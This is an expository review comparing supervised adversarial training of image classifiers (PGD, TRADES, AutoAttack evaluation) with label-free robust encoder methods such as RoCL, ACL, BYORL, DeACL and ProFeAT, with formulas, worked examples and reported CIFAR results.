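# Self-supervised and supervised adversarial training compared: robust accuracy and the need for labels

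## Adversarial training, and where it uses labels

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, ship or lorry. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Anyone who can compute how the output depends on each pixel can usually change the answer by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

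Adversarial training is the most successful defence so far. During training, the developer attacks each picture and teaches the network to classify the attacked version correctly. The ordinary, supervised form needs a label, the name of the correct class, for every training picture. It also needs many more pictures than ordinary training, so labelling them is expensive, as Addepalli, Dey and Babu point out in *ProFeAT* (2024).

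Since 2020, several groups have tried to do most of the training on unlabelled pictures. They first train an encoder, which is the network without its final classification layer, on attacked pictures without labels. The encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers called a feature vector. They then add a classifier on top. Whether this approach can match supervised adversarial training depends partly on the encoder and partly on how researchers attach and test the classifier.

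### Attacks and the perturbation budget

An attack needs a limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a ship. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Under the most common rule, the ℓ∞ norm, every colour value in the picture may change, but none by more than ε. The usual budget for small pictures is 8/255, which means that each colour value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, may rise or fall by at most 8. Another rule, the ℓ2 norm, limits the overall size of the change and lets a few pixels change a lot. Both rules approximate the requirement that the picture look the same to a person, which nobody knows how to define exactly.

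The standard way to search inside the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the basis of both attack and defence. Write $x$ for the picture, $y$ for its label, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Starting from a random point within the budget, the attack repeats

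$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value moves by the same step α. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original picture back within that limit. For training on small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps with α = 2 and ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. The steps add up to 14, enough to reach the edge of the allowed range and move along it. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

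PGD is a white-box attack, so the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through them. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and look at the outputs.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big).$$

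The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the change δ, within the budget, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses weights that keep the average loss low despite the attack. In practice, for each batch of pictures, the developer runs PGD, replaces the pictures with their attacked versions, and takes one ordinary training step. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions. Neural networks don't meet its assumptions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily anyway. The method is slow because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

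Both the outer and inner problems in this objective use the label $y$. The outer problem uses it to train the classifier, and the inner problem uses it to identify the correct class, whose loss the attack tries to raise. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, give this as the reason the method and its many variants stayed within supervised learning for so long. Adversarial training without labels therefore requires a replacement for $y$ in both problems.

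### TRADES, and a worked example

Zhang and colleagues came to a different loss by splitting the error in two. A classifier fails on an attacked picture either because it was already wrong on the clean one, or because it was right but the picture lies so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change carries it across. So

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

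Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. In the form that Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, use, the loss for one picture is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another and is zero only when they are the same. The weight β sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

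In an example with two classes, a picture belongs to the first class. The network outputs probabilities (0.9, 0.1) for the clean picture and (0.6, 0.4) for the attacked one, and β is 6.

- The label term is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105.
- The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.226.
- Multiplied by β, the stability term is about 1.36, and the total loss about 1.46.

Almost all of the loss comes from the difference between the two predictions, even though both are correct. If the correct class were the second one, the label term would rise to −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30, but the stability term would stay at 1.36 because it doesn't use the label. The plain adversarial loss of Mądry and colleagues can't be computed without the label. It is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 if the first class is correct and −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 if the second is.

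The order of the two predictions affects the value of the stability term. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the attacked prediction first, which would make the term about 1.87. Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy in both terms and noted that one may swap the two predictions in the second. The label enters in the same place in all of these versions.

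The attack in TRADES also uses no labels, since it looks for the change to the image that moves the prediction furthest from the clean one, whether or not the clean prediction is correct. PGD can't start from the unaltered image, because the two predictions are identical there, so the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the image before the first step.

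Raising β increases robustness but lowers accuracy on clean images. Zhang and colleagues (2019) raised β from 0.1 to 5 when training ResNet-18, a small network, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, while accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. For their main experiments, they set β to 1 or 6.

They also saw what followed from a stability term without labels: a developer can estimate it on unlabelled pictures, and more of them give a better estimate. This is the opening for everything that comes after. Fan and colleagues write the label-free version of the min-max problem as

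$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell_{\text{pre}}(x+\delta,\, x;\, \theta) \Big),$$

where $\ell_{\text{pre}}$ is some loss that compares the attacked picture with the clean one. The label has gone, and the picture itself has taken its place as the reference. Qi and Shah (2022), in their survey *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, set out the supervised and the label-free problems in the same way, with a contrastive loss, one that compares differently cropped or recoloured versions of pictures, in place of the classification loss.

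But a network that returns the same probabilities for every picture has a stability term of zero, and no attack can change its answer. On ten equally common classes it would be right 10% of the time, attacked or not. The label term in TRADES rules this out. Gowal, Huang and colleagues met the same problem while training encoders without labels, and remark in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* (2021) that a collapsed representation, which is the same for every picture, is a perfect defence against attack. A label-free method therefore needs another way to give the attacker a target and to make the encoder represent different pictures differently.

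### The pictures and the networks

Most of the evidence comes from a few public image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has a hundred classes, which leaves only 500 training pictures for each. STL-10 also has ten classes, with a small labelled part and a much larger unlabelled one, so it suits methods that can learn without labels. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million full-size photographs in a thousand classes. Attacking models on ImageNet takes far more computation, and researchers often halve the perturbation budget to 4/255.

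Work on label-free encoders usually uses ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers that is small by current standards. Supervised adversarial training commonly uses WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers, each about ten times as wide as in a plain residual network. The difference in size matters because robustness requires capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that a network large enough to learn the clean task could fail completely when trained against PGD, predicting the same class for every input. A score from one network is therefore a poor guide to a score from the other.

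### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a stated budget. A network's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, because any picture it misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error in robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so the attack has to be named. The same wide CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues (2017) scored 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Each robust accuracy figure is an upper bound because it counts the pictures on which one attack failed, and a better attack might succeed on some of them.

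Mądry and colleagues hoped that PGD came close to finding the true maximum loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual pictures, found that it nearly always ended at a similar loss, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This has held up fairly well for networks trained with their method, but not for defences in general.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the problem to ordinary PGD's fixed step size, which the tester can choose badly, and its cross-entropy loss. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero and often rounds to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's raw outputs (its logits) by a large constant can therefore leave PGD with no gradient to follow,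 even though it changes none of the network's answers.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing left to tune:

1. a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves the step when progress stalls, and restarts from the best point so far;
2. the same attack with another loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the answer;
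4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses random search and no gradients.

Take a picture that the network still classifies correctly, and call its three largest logits $a$, $b$ and $c$, in falling order, so that $a$ belongs to the correct class. The basic form of the new loss is then

$$-\,\frac{a-b}{a-c}.$$

Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so rescaling them can't defeat the attack as it can with cross-entropy. AutoAttack counts the model as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

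Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. The released TRADES model, a WideResNet-34-10 with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, had 56.43% robust accuracy under PGD with 1,000 steps and 53.08% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 84.92%, so in the terms of Zhang and colleagues it had a natural error of about 15 points and a boundary error of at least about 32. Another CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% robust accuracy under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks and 0% under the second. AutoAttack has since become a common way to compare defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank them and covered more than 120 models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

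### Gradient masking

The model that went from 89.48% to 0% is an extreme case of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples, although other search methods still can. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. They found no sign of masking in the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

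They also listed symptoms of obfuscated gradients: one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps; black-box attacks beat white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more; random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss; and a larger budget does not help the attacker, or an unlimited one still fails on some images. These are good reasons for suspicion, but their absence proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list does not cover every case and cannot serve as a conclusive test.

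Adversarial training can also produce models with misleading gradients, which cause PGD to overstate their robustness. Li and colleagues (2024) trained TRADES on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing only the random seed between runs. One run scored 24.41% under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack, a normal gap. Another scored 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack, so it looked better than the first by PGD even though its AutoAttack accuracy was about half as high. The problem appeared in 7 of 10 runs in that setting and in none with β = 6.

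Masking matters when comparing label-free with supervised training. Fan and colleagues (2021) tested AdvCL, their label-free method, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, training a linear classifier on clean images on top of the frozen encoder. AdvCL's robust accuracy was 50.45% under 20-step PGD, compared with 44.40% for the supervised encoder, but under AutoAttack the figures were 42.57% and 42.22%. They had checked AdvCL for two symptoms of masking by varying the attack's budget and number of steps, and it outperformed its rivals at every setting. AdvCL's drop of about eight points between the two attacks does not prove masking, but it does mean that a lead under PGD alone is weak evidence of greater robustness.

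### From encoder to classifier

An encoder alone has no robust accuracy, because it outputs a feature vector rather than a class. A final layer has to be added and trained, which requires labels even if the encoder was trained without them. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) evaluates encoders in the three usual ways. In what follows, $e(x)$ is the feature vector, and $W$ and $b$ are the parameters of the final layer.

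The standard linear probe freezes the encoder and trains only the final layer, on clean labelled pictures:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathrm{CE}\big(W e(x) + b,\; y\big).$$

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that means about 5,000 trainable weights, compared with about 11 million in the encoder. No attack takes place at this stage, so any robustness in the finished classifier must come from the encoder.

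In the adversarial linear probe the encoder stays frozen too, and the labels are the same, but each labelled picture comes under attack first:

$$\min_{W,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(W e(x+\delta) + b,\; y\big).$$

The attacker computes gradients through the whole network to find δ, while the training step changes only $W$ and $b$. The final layer can learn to give more weight to the features that attacks disturb least, but it cannot make the features themselves more robust.

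Adversarial full fine-tuning solves the same problem over all the weights, including the encoder's, so every labelled image affects the entire network. It is supervised adversarial training, with either the plain loss or TRADES, and differs from the usual recipe only in starting from pretrained weights instead of random ones.

All three use the labels of the full training set unless researchers report otherwise. When a "label-free" encoder scores well on CIFAR-10, its last layer has normally been trained with 50,000 labels. The score therefore shows that the encoder can learn without labels, but not how few labels the whole system needs. Researchers also apply the same procedures to encoders from supervised adversarial training, replacing the final layer with a newly trained one. This makes the last step of the comparison fair, though the supervised encoder has already used its labels once.

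A fourth option, ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on clean images, is left out because it removes the encoder's robustness. When Addepalli and colleagues (2024) tried it on a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from above 26% to almost zero. Adversarially training a linear probe on an encoder that had not been adversarially trained also gave 0% robust accuracy. The encoder must therefore already be robust, or adversarial training must make it robust.

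Researchers disagree about which procedure deserves the most weight. Addepalli and colleagues prefer the standard linear probe because, they argue, full fine-tuning changes the encoder so much that the result may depend more on the number of training rounds, the learning rate or the value of β than on the pretraining. Fan and colleagues add that a developer who must retrain every weight adversarially loses much of the benefit of a robust encoder. Both arguments are sound if the aim is to compare encoders. But a developer who wants the most robust classifier, and has the labels and computing time for full fine-tuning, has no reason to keep the encoder frozen. Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning is the case that matters in practice.

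## How robust encoders are trained without labels

Adversarial training can do without labels by using the losses of ordinary self-supervised learning. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes these losses as combining a term that rewards agreement between altered versions of the same picture with a means of preventing collapse to a constant output. A robust method attacks one or more of these versions to break the agreement, then trains the encoder to restore it.

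Researchers have trained robust encoders without labels in three main ways. Contrastive methods compare each image with the others in its batch. BYORL compares the encoder with a slowly changing copy of itself. DeACL and ProFeAT compare the encoder with a second, non-robust encoder that is already trained.

### Contrastive methods

Most contrastive work on robustness builds on SimCLR, a method from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). SimCLR makes two views of each picture by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder $e$ turns each view into a feature vector, and a small extra network $g$, the projection head, turns that into another vector $z$. A batch of $N$ pictures gives $2N$ such vectors. Each has one positive partner, the other view of the same picture, and $2(N-1)$ negatives, the views of all the other pictures. The loss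 for a positive pair $(i,j)$ is

$$\ell_{\text{con}}(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The formula is the cross-entropy of an ordinary classifier, except that each picture is its own class. After training, the developer discards $g$ and keeps $e$.

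In a batch of two pictures with τ = 0.5, a view with similarity 0.8 to its partner and 0.2 and 0 to the two views of the other picture has a loss of about 0.41. An attack that lowers the first similarity to 0.3 and raises the others to 0.6 and 0.1 increases the loss to about 1.25, and the view now resembles the wrong picture more than its own partner. No attack could raise the loss of an encoder that returned the same vector for every input, but the negatives would make that loss high, at ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for this batch and ln 1,023 ≈ 6.93 for a batch of 512 pictures.

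Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, showed that SimCLR by itself gives an encoder that attacks easily fool. Their method, RoCL, runs PGD on one view $v$, but follows the gradient of the contrastive loss instead of the label loss. The result is an attacked view $v^{\text{adv}}$ that the network confuses with some other picture. RoCL then adds this view to the positives. If $\mathcal{L}(a; P)$ is the contrastive loss for view $a$ with a set of positives $P$, whose exponentials are added together in the numerator, and $v'$ is the second clean view, the training loss is

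$$\mathcal{L}\big(v;\{v', v^{\text{adv}}\}\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(v^{\text{adv}};\{v'\}\big).$$

The first term adds the positives together, so a high similarity between the two clean views is enough to make the term small. The second term acts directly on the attacked view and pulls it back towards the image it came from.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, developed a similar method, ACL, in the same year. They tried attacking both views, attacking only one, and training on a clean pair and an attacked pair together. The last arrangement, which they call dual stream, worked best. For each batch it goes as follows:

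1. Make two views, $v$ and $v'$, of every picture.
2. Run five steps of PGD to find changes δ and δ′, one for each view, that raise the contrastive loss between the two attacked views.
3. Compute the loss on the clean pair and on the attacked pair, and add them:

$$\ell_{\text{con}}(v, v';\,\theta, \mathrm{bn}) + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{con}}(v+\delta,\, v'+\delta';\,\theta, \mathrm{bn}_{\text{adv}}).$$

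4. Update the weights to lower the total.

Jiang and colleagues set α to 1. Unlike TRADES, this loss does not compare an attacked view with its own clean version. The clean and attacked pairs affect each other only through the shared weights θ.

Residual networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract the batch mean from each channel, divide by the standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. Clean and attacked pictures produce clearly different means and variances inside the network. Jiang and colleagues found that using a single set of normalisation parameters for both harmed the pretraining, so ACL keeps one set for clean pictures (bn) and another for attacked ones (bn_adv), but shares all the convolutional weights. For fine-tuning and testing they use bn_adv by default, even on clean pictures, because it gives higher robustness.

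AdvCL, the method of Fan and colleagues, attacks the whole, unaltered picture instead of a crop, adds a view that contains only the picture's fine detail, and adds an adversarial classification loss on pseudo-labels. With $h$ for a linear classifier and $c$ for the pseudo-label, the loss is

$$\max_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{con}}\big(v, v', x+\delta, x_{\text{high}}\big) + \lambda \max_{\delta'}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(e(x+\delta')),\, c\big).$$

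The view $x_{\text{high}}$ is the picture with its low frequencies removed using a Fourier transform. The pseudo-labels come from k-means, an algorithm that sorts feature vectors into a chosen number of clusters. Fan and colleagues took these vectors from another encoder they had pretrained on ImageNet without labels, so AdvCL draws on far more pictures than RoCL or ACL.

Most of the gain came from attacking the whole image, as an attacker does at test time. SimCLR's crops may show only a small part of the image. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18, a standard linear probe and 20-step PGD, robust accuracy was 50.19% with attacked whole images and at best 43.51% with attacked crops. The fine-detail view added 0.26 points, and removing the pseudo-labels from the complete method lowered robust accuracy by 1.56 points.

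DynACL, from Luo and colleagues, keeps ACL's two pairs but gradually weakens the cropping and colour distortion during training. They found that strong distortions harm robustness in two ways. First, the training pictures no longer resemble the test pictures. By one statistical measure, the gap was six times as large as with the mild flips and shifts of supervised training. Second, different classes can become impossible to separate. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can turn two pictures into the same picture if none of their colour values differ by more than 16/255. If the two belong to different classes, no classifier can classify both correctly. No two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes are that close under the usual supervised distortions, but under SimCLR's the smallest distance falls almost to zero, probably because some crops are entirely black or entirely white.

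But contrastive learning needs strong distortions to learn useful features at all, and a constant medium strength gave Luo and colleagues only part of the improvement they wanted. DynACL therefore starts at full strength and reduces it every 50 epochs (passes through the training set) until almost nothing but the horizontal flip remains. If $s$ is the current strength, between 1 and 0, the loss is

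$$(1-w)\,\ell_{\text{clean}} + (1+w)\,\ell_{\text{attacked}}, \qquad w = \tfrac{2}{3}(1-s).$$

The two pairs start with equal weight. By the end, the attacked pair counts almost five times as much as the clean one.

DynACL++ adds a short final stage that trains the encoder to predict pseudo-labels. K-means clusters the images by the features that the encoder produces with its clean normalisation parameters, and each image's cluster number becomes its pseudo-label. Luo and colleagues first train a linear classifier on these pseudo-labels with the encoder frozen. They then unfreeze the encoder and train the whole network for about 25 epochs with TRADES, a supervised adversarial training loss, using the pseudo-labels in place of real labels.

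*Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (Yu, Lou and colleagues, 2022) also identifies a conflict inside the contrastive loss, which it calls identity confusion. In the example above, the attacked view had moved close to the other picture. Training pulls the clean view towards its attacked version, and so towards the other picture, while the negatives push it away from that picture. The paper proposes two remedies. The first makes the attacked view move more than the clean one when the loss draws the two together. The second gives attacked views extra weight as negatives for the pictures they have come to resemble. Either can replace the loss in RoCL or AdvCL.

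Recent work applies contrastive adversarial training to CLIP, a model trained on web pictures and their captions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attacks web pictures and trains CLIP's picture encoder to match each one with its caption again. This method needs no class labels but still relies on human descriptions, so it tests learning without supervision less strictly than RoCL or ACL. The captions seem to matter, because training with the same kind of loss on ImageNet pictures without real captions did not improve robustness.

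### BYORL and agreement without negatives

Contrastive methods need many negatives, and therefore large batches or a memory bank of earlier images. Large batches take a lot of compute in adversarial training because every image needs an attack. Gowal and colleagues avoided this problem with BYORL, a robust version of BYOL ("Bootstrap Your Own Latent"), which uses no negatives.

It has two networks. The online network, with weights θ, consists of an encoder $e$, a projector $g$ and a predictor $q$. The target network, with weights ξ, has the same encoder and projector but no predictor. One view of a picture, $v'$, goes through the target network unattacked and gives a vector $z' = g(e(v';\xi);\xi)$. The attacker then changes the other view, $v$, so that the online network's prediction of $z'$ becomes as bad as possible, and training adjusts θ to make the prediction good again:

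$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BYORL}} = 2 - 2\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \cos\Big(q\big(g(e(v+\delta;\theta);\theta);\theta\big),\; z'\Big).$$

The loss is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 4 when they point in opposite directions. BYORL computes it twice for each picture, swapping the views the second time. Gowal and colleagues normally used 40 PGD steps for the attack, while ACL used five.

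Gradients change only the online network. After each step, the target network moves a little towards it:

$$\xi \leftarrow \tau\xi + (1-\tau)\theta.$$

In this formula, τ is a decay rate, not a temperature. It starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training. At 0.996, the target network would take about 173 steps to move halfway to the online network if the online network's weights stayed fixed.

If both networks returned the same constant vector for every picture, the cosine would be 1 and BYORL's loss would be 0, its lowest possible value. In SimCLR, an encoder that did this would have a high loss because it couldn't distinguish the positive from the negatives. BYORL's formula doesn't rule out the constant solution, but in practice the slowly updated target network prevents it, because the online network always has to predict vectors that still differ from picture to picture.

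Adversarial training makes collapse more likely, since no attack can change a constant output. Gowal and colleagues tried giving the online network both the clean and the attacked view and rewarding agreement between its two predictions. This resembles the stability term in TRADES, but without a label term beside it, it increased the risk of collapse, so they left it out.

They also tried attacking through the target network, which made training less stable. The online network then received only clean images, so its batch-normalisation statistics didn't fit attacked ones. ACL uses separate parameters to handle this difference.

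*An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (Ghofrani and Jamshidi, 2025) describes a newer method that, like BYORL and unlike SimCLR, trains for agreement without negatives. The method takes 16 crops of each picture, attacks each crop separately, and pulls the 16 resulting vectors towards their average. It has no target network and prevents collapse with a loss term that rewards vectors for spreading out over many directions, which a constant output can't do. To save computation, it uses "free" adversarial training, a technique from supervised learning in which one gradient calculation updates both the attack and the weights.

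### Distillation from a non-robust teacher

RoCL, ACL and BYORL learn features and robustness at the same time. But feature learning works best with strong distortions and low weight decay (a penalty on large weights), while adversarial training usually needs the opposite. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeACL, which separates the two stages. It first trains an ordinary encoder with SimCLR, without any attacks, and then freezes it to serve as the teacher, $T$. A second encoder, the student $S$, learns to reproduce the teacher's feature vectors and to keep its own vectors stable under attack.

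Write $d(a,b) = 1-\cos(a,b)$ for the difference in direction between two vectors. The student's loss is

$$d\big(S(x),\,T(x)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(S(x+\delta),\,S(x)\big), \qquad \lambda = 2.$$

Zhang and colleagues modelled this loss on TRADES. The teacher's vector replaces the label, so the loss measures agreement with the teacher instead of cross-entropy, and the stability term uses the cosine instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the student's clean vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the teacher's vector and 0.70 with the student's own attacked vector, the teacher term is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, the stability term is 2 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.60, and the total is 0.65.

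The teacher isn't robust, but this does no direct harm because it only processes clean pictures. Freezing the teacher protects against collapse. A student that returned the same vector for every picture would have a perfect stability term, but it couldn't match the teacher, whose vectors differ between pictures. In BYORL, by contrast, the target network can drift towards a constant output along with the online network.

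Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested several other choices. The divergence used in TRADES did much worse than the cosine. A single term that pulled the attacked vector to the teacher's, without the student's clean vector in between, also did worse. Starting the student from the teacher's weights instead of random ones made little difference.

ProFeAT, the method of Addepalli and colleagues, also uses a teacher and a student but ties the student's features less closely to the teacher's. SimCLR trains the teacher to recognise a picture after cropping and recolouring, whereas the student will eventually be used for a different task. A student that copies the teacher's final features exactly also copies this specialisation. ProFeAT therefore puts the teacher's projection head on top of the student, freezes it, and compares the two networks' outputs both before and after the head. In the table,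 $S_p$ and $T_p$ are the outputs after the head.

| Method | Term that supplies the target | Stability term | What the attack increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | $\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)$ | $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x+\delta))$ | $\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x+\delta))$ |
| DeACL | $d(S(x),T(x))$ | $\lambda\,d(S(x+\delta),S(x))$ | $d(S(x+\delta),T(x))$ |
| ProFeAT | $\tfrac12\big[d(S(x),T(x)) + d(S_p(x),T_p(x))\big]$ | $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[d(S(x+\delta),S(x)) + d(S_p(x+\delta),S_p(x))\big]$ | $d(S(x+\delta),S(x)) + d(S_p(x+\delta),T_p(x))$ |

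Addepalli and colleagues compare the student with the teacher both before and after the head, and require stability in both places too. They would have preferred to make the comparison only after the head and to require stability only before it, in the features that a classifier will use, but that version either failed to become robust or collapsed. They also give the student strongly distorted images, which make the attacks more varied, and the teacher mildly distorted ones, which make its targets more reliable.

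With the projection head, the student copies the teacher's features less closely. In a test without attacks, on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-34-10, adding a head lowered the average cosine similarity between student and teacher features from 0.94 to 0.19 and raised accuracy from 64.90% to 73.14%. With adversarial training, a head alone raised clean accuracy from 50.71% to 57.51%, but robust accuracy barely changed, from 24.63% to 24.10% under GAMA, a strong attack that usually gives results close to AutoAttack's. This head was new and trainable; the finished method adds the teacher's frozen head, the double losses and the mixed distortions.

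Several later papers use an existing large encoder as the teacher instead of training one. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) fine-tunes pretrained encoders with DeACL's two terms. FARE, a 2024 method for CLIP by Schlarmann and colleagues, uses only one term, the squared distance between the student's vector for the attacked picture and the teacher's vector for the clean one. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) also studies robust versions of DINO and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone.

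FARE's loss is nearly the single-term version that did worse in the DeACL experiments, and it has shown similar weaknesses since. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that it made the early part of training unstable and cost much clean accuracy at budgets of 8/255 and 10/255. Their own method, LORE, brings back a term for clean pictures, in the form of a limit on how far the student may move from the teacher:

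$$\max_{\delta}\|S(x+\delta)-T(x)\|^2 + \lambda(x)\Big(\|S(x)-T(x)\|^2 - \rho\,\|T(x)\|^2\Big).$$

The bracket is positive when the student's clean vector has moved further than the limit ρ. A small extra network sets the weight λ(x) for each picture and raises it where the student exceeds the limit. DeACL, by contrast, uses one fixed weight for all pictures. LORE's main experiments use CLIP as the teacher, whose features already reflect what people wrote in captions. Khodabandeh and colleagues also applied LORE to DINOv2, which is closer to DeACL's label-free setting.

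### What the label would add

Unlike all these methods, TRADES uses labels that show which pictures belong to the same class. Two photographs of different cats have the same label, so its label term trains the model to give both the same answer, and its attack looks for changes in the class probabilities. An attack on a feature vector can succeed by making one cat look like another to the encoder, even though confusing the two would not be an error in classifying animals. The encoder therefore uses some of its capacity to resist harmless changes. Luo and colleagues describe this as a gap between telling single pictures apart and telling classes apart, and warn that robustness at the first task may not carry over fully to the second.

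Contrastive methods treat every other picture in the batch as a negative to push away, including pictures of the same class. In a batch of 512 from CIFAR-10, about 102 of each view's 1,022 negatives show the same class. This matters less when there are many classes. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) compares a contrastive loss with a version that uses labels to leave same-class pictures out of the negatives. With $C$ classes, the two losses differ by at most $\log(1+e^2/(C-1))$, which is about 0.60 for ten classes and 0.07 for a hundred. However, the result concerns contrastive training without adversarial examples, and even the version with labels doesn't pull pictures of the same class together.

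BYORL uses no negative pairs, so its loss doesn't push images of two different cats apart, but it doesn't pull them together either. Any grouping by class has to come indirectly, from crops and colour changes that make different images of the same class look alike. A student in DeACL or ProFeAT gets whatever grouping its teacher learned this way.

Addepalli and colleagues tested how much a teacher trained with labels would help a student. On CIFAR-100, without attacks or a projection head, a student scored six points below its self-supervised teacher, which had 70.85% accuracy. Another student scored almost two points above its supervised teacher, whose accuracy they had deliberately limited to 69.96%. Under adversarial training, replacing the self-supervised teacher with a TRADES model raised the student's robust accuracy against the GAMA attack from 24.63% to 27.17%. The TRADES teacher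 was already robust as well as trained with labels, so the labels may explain only part of that increase.

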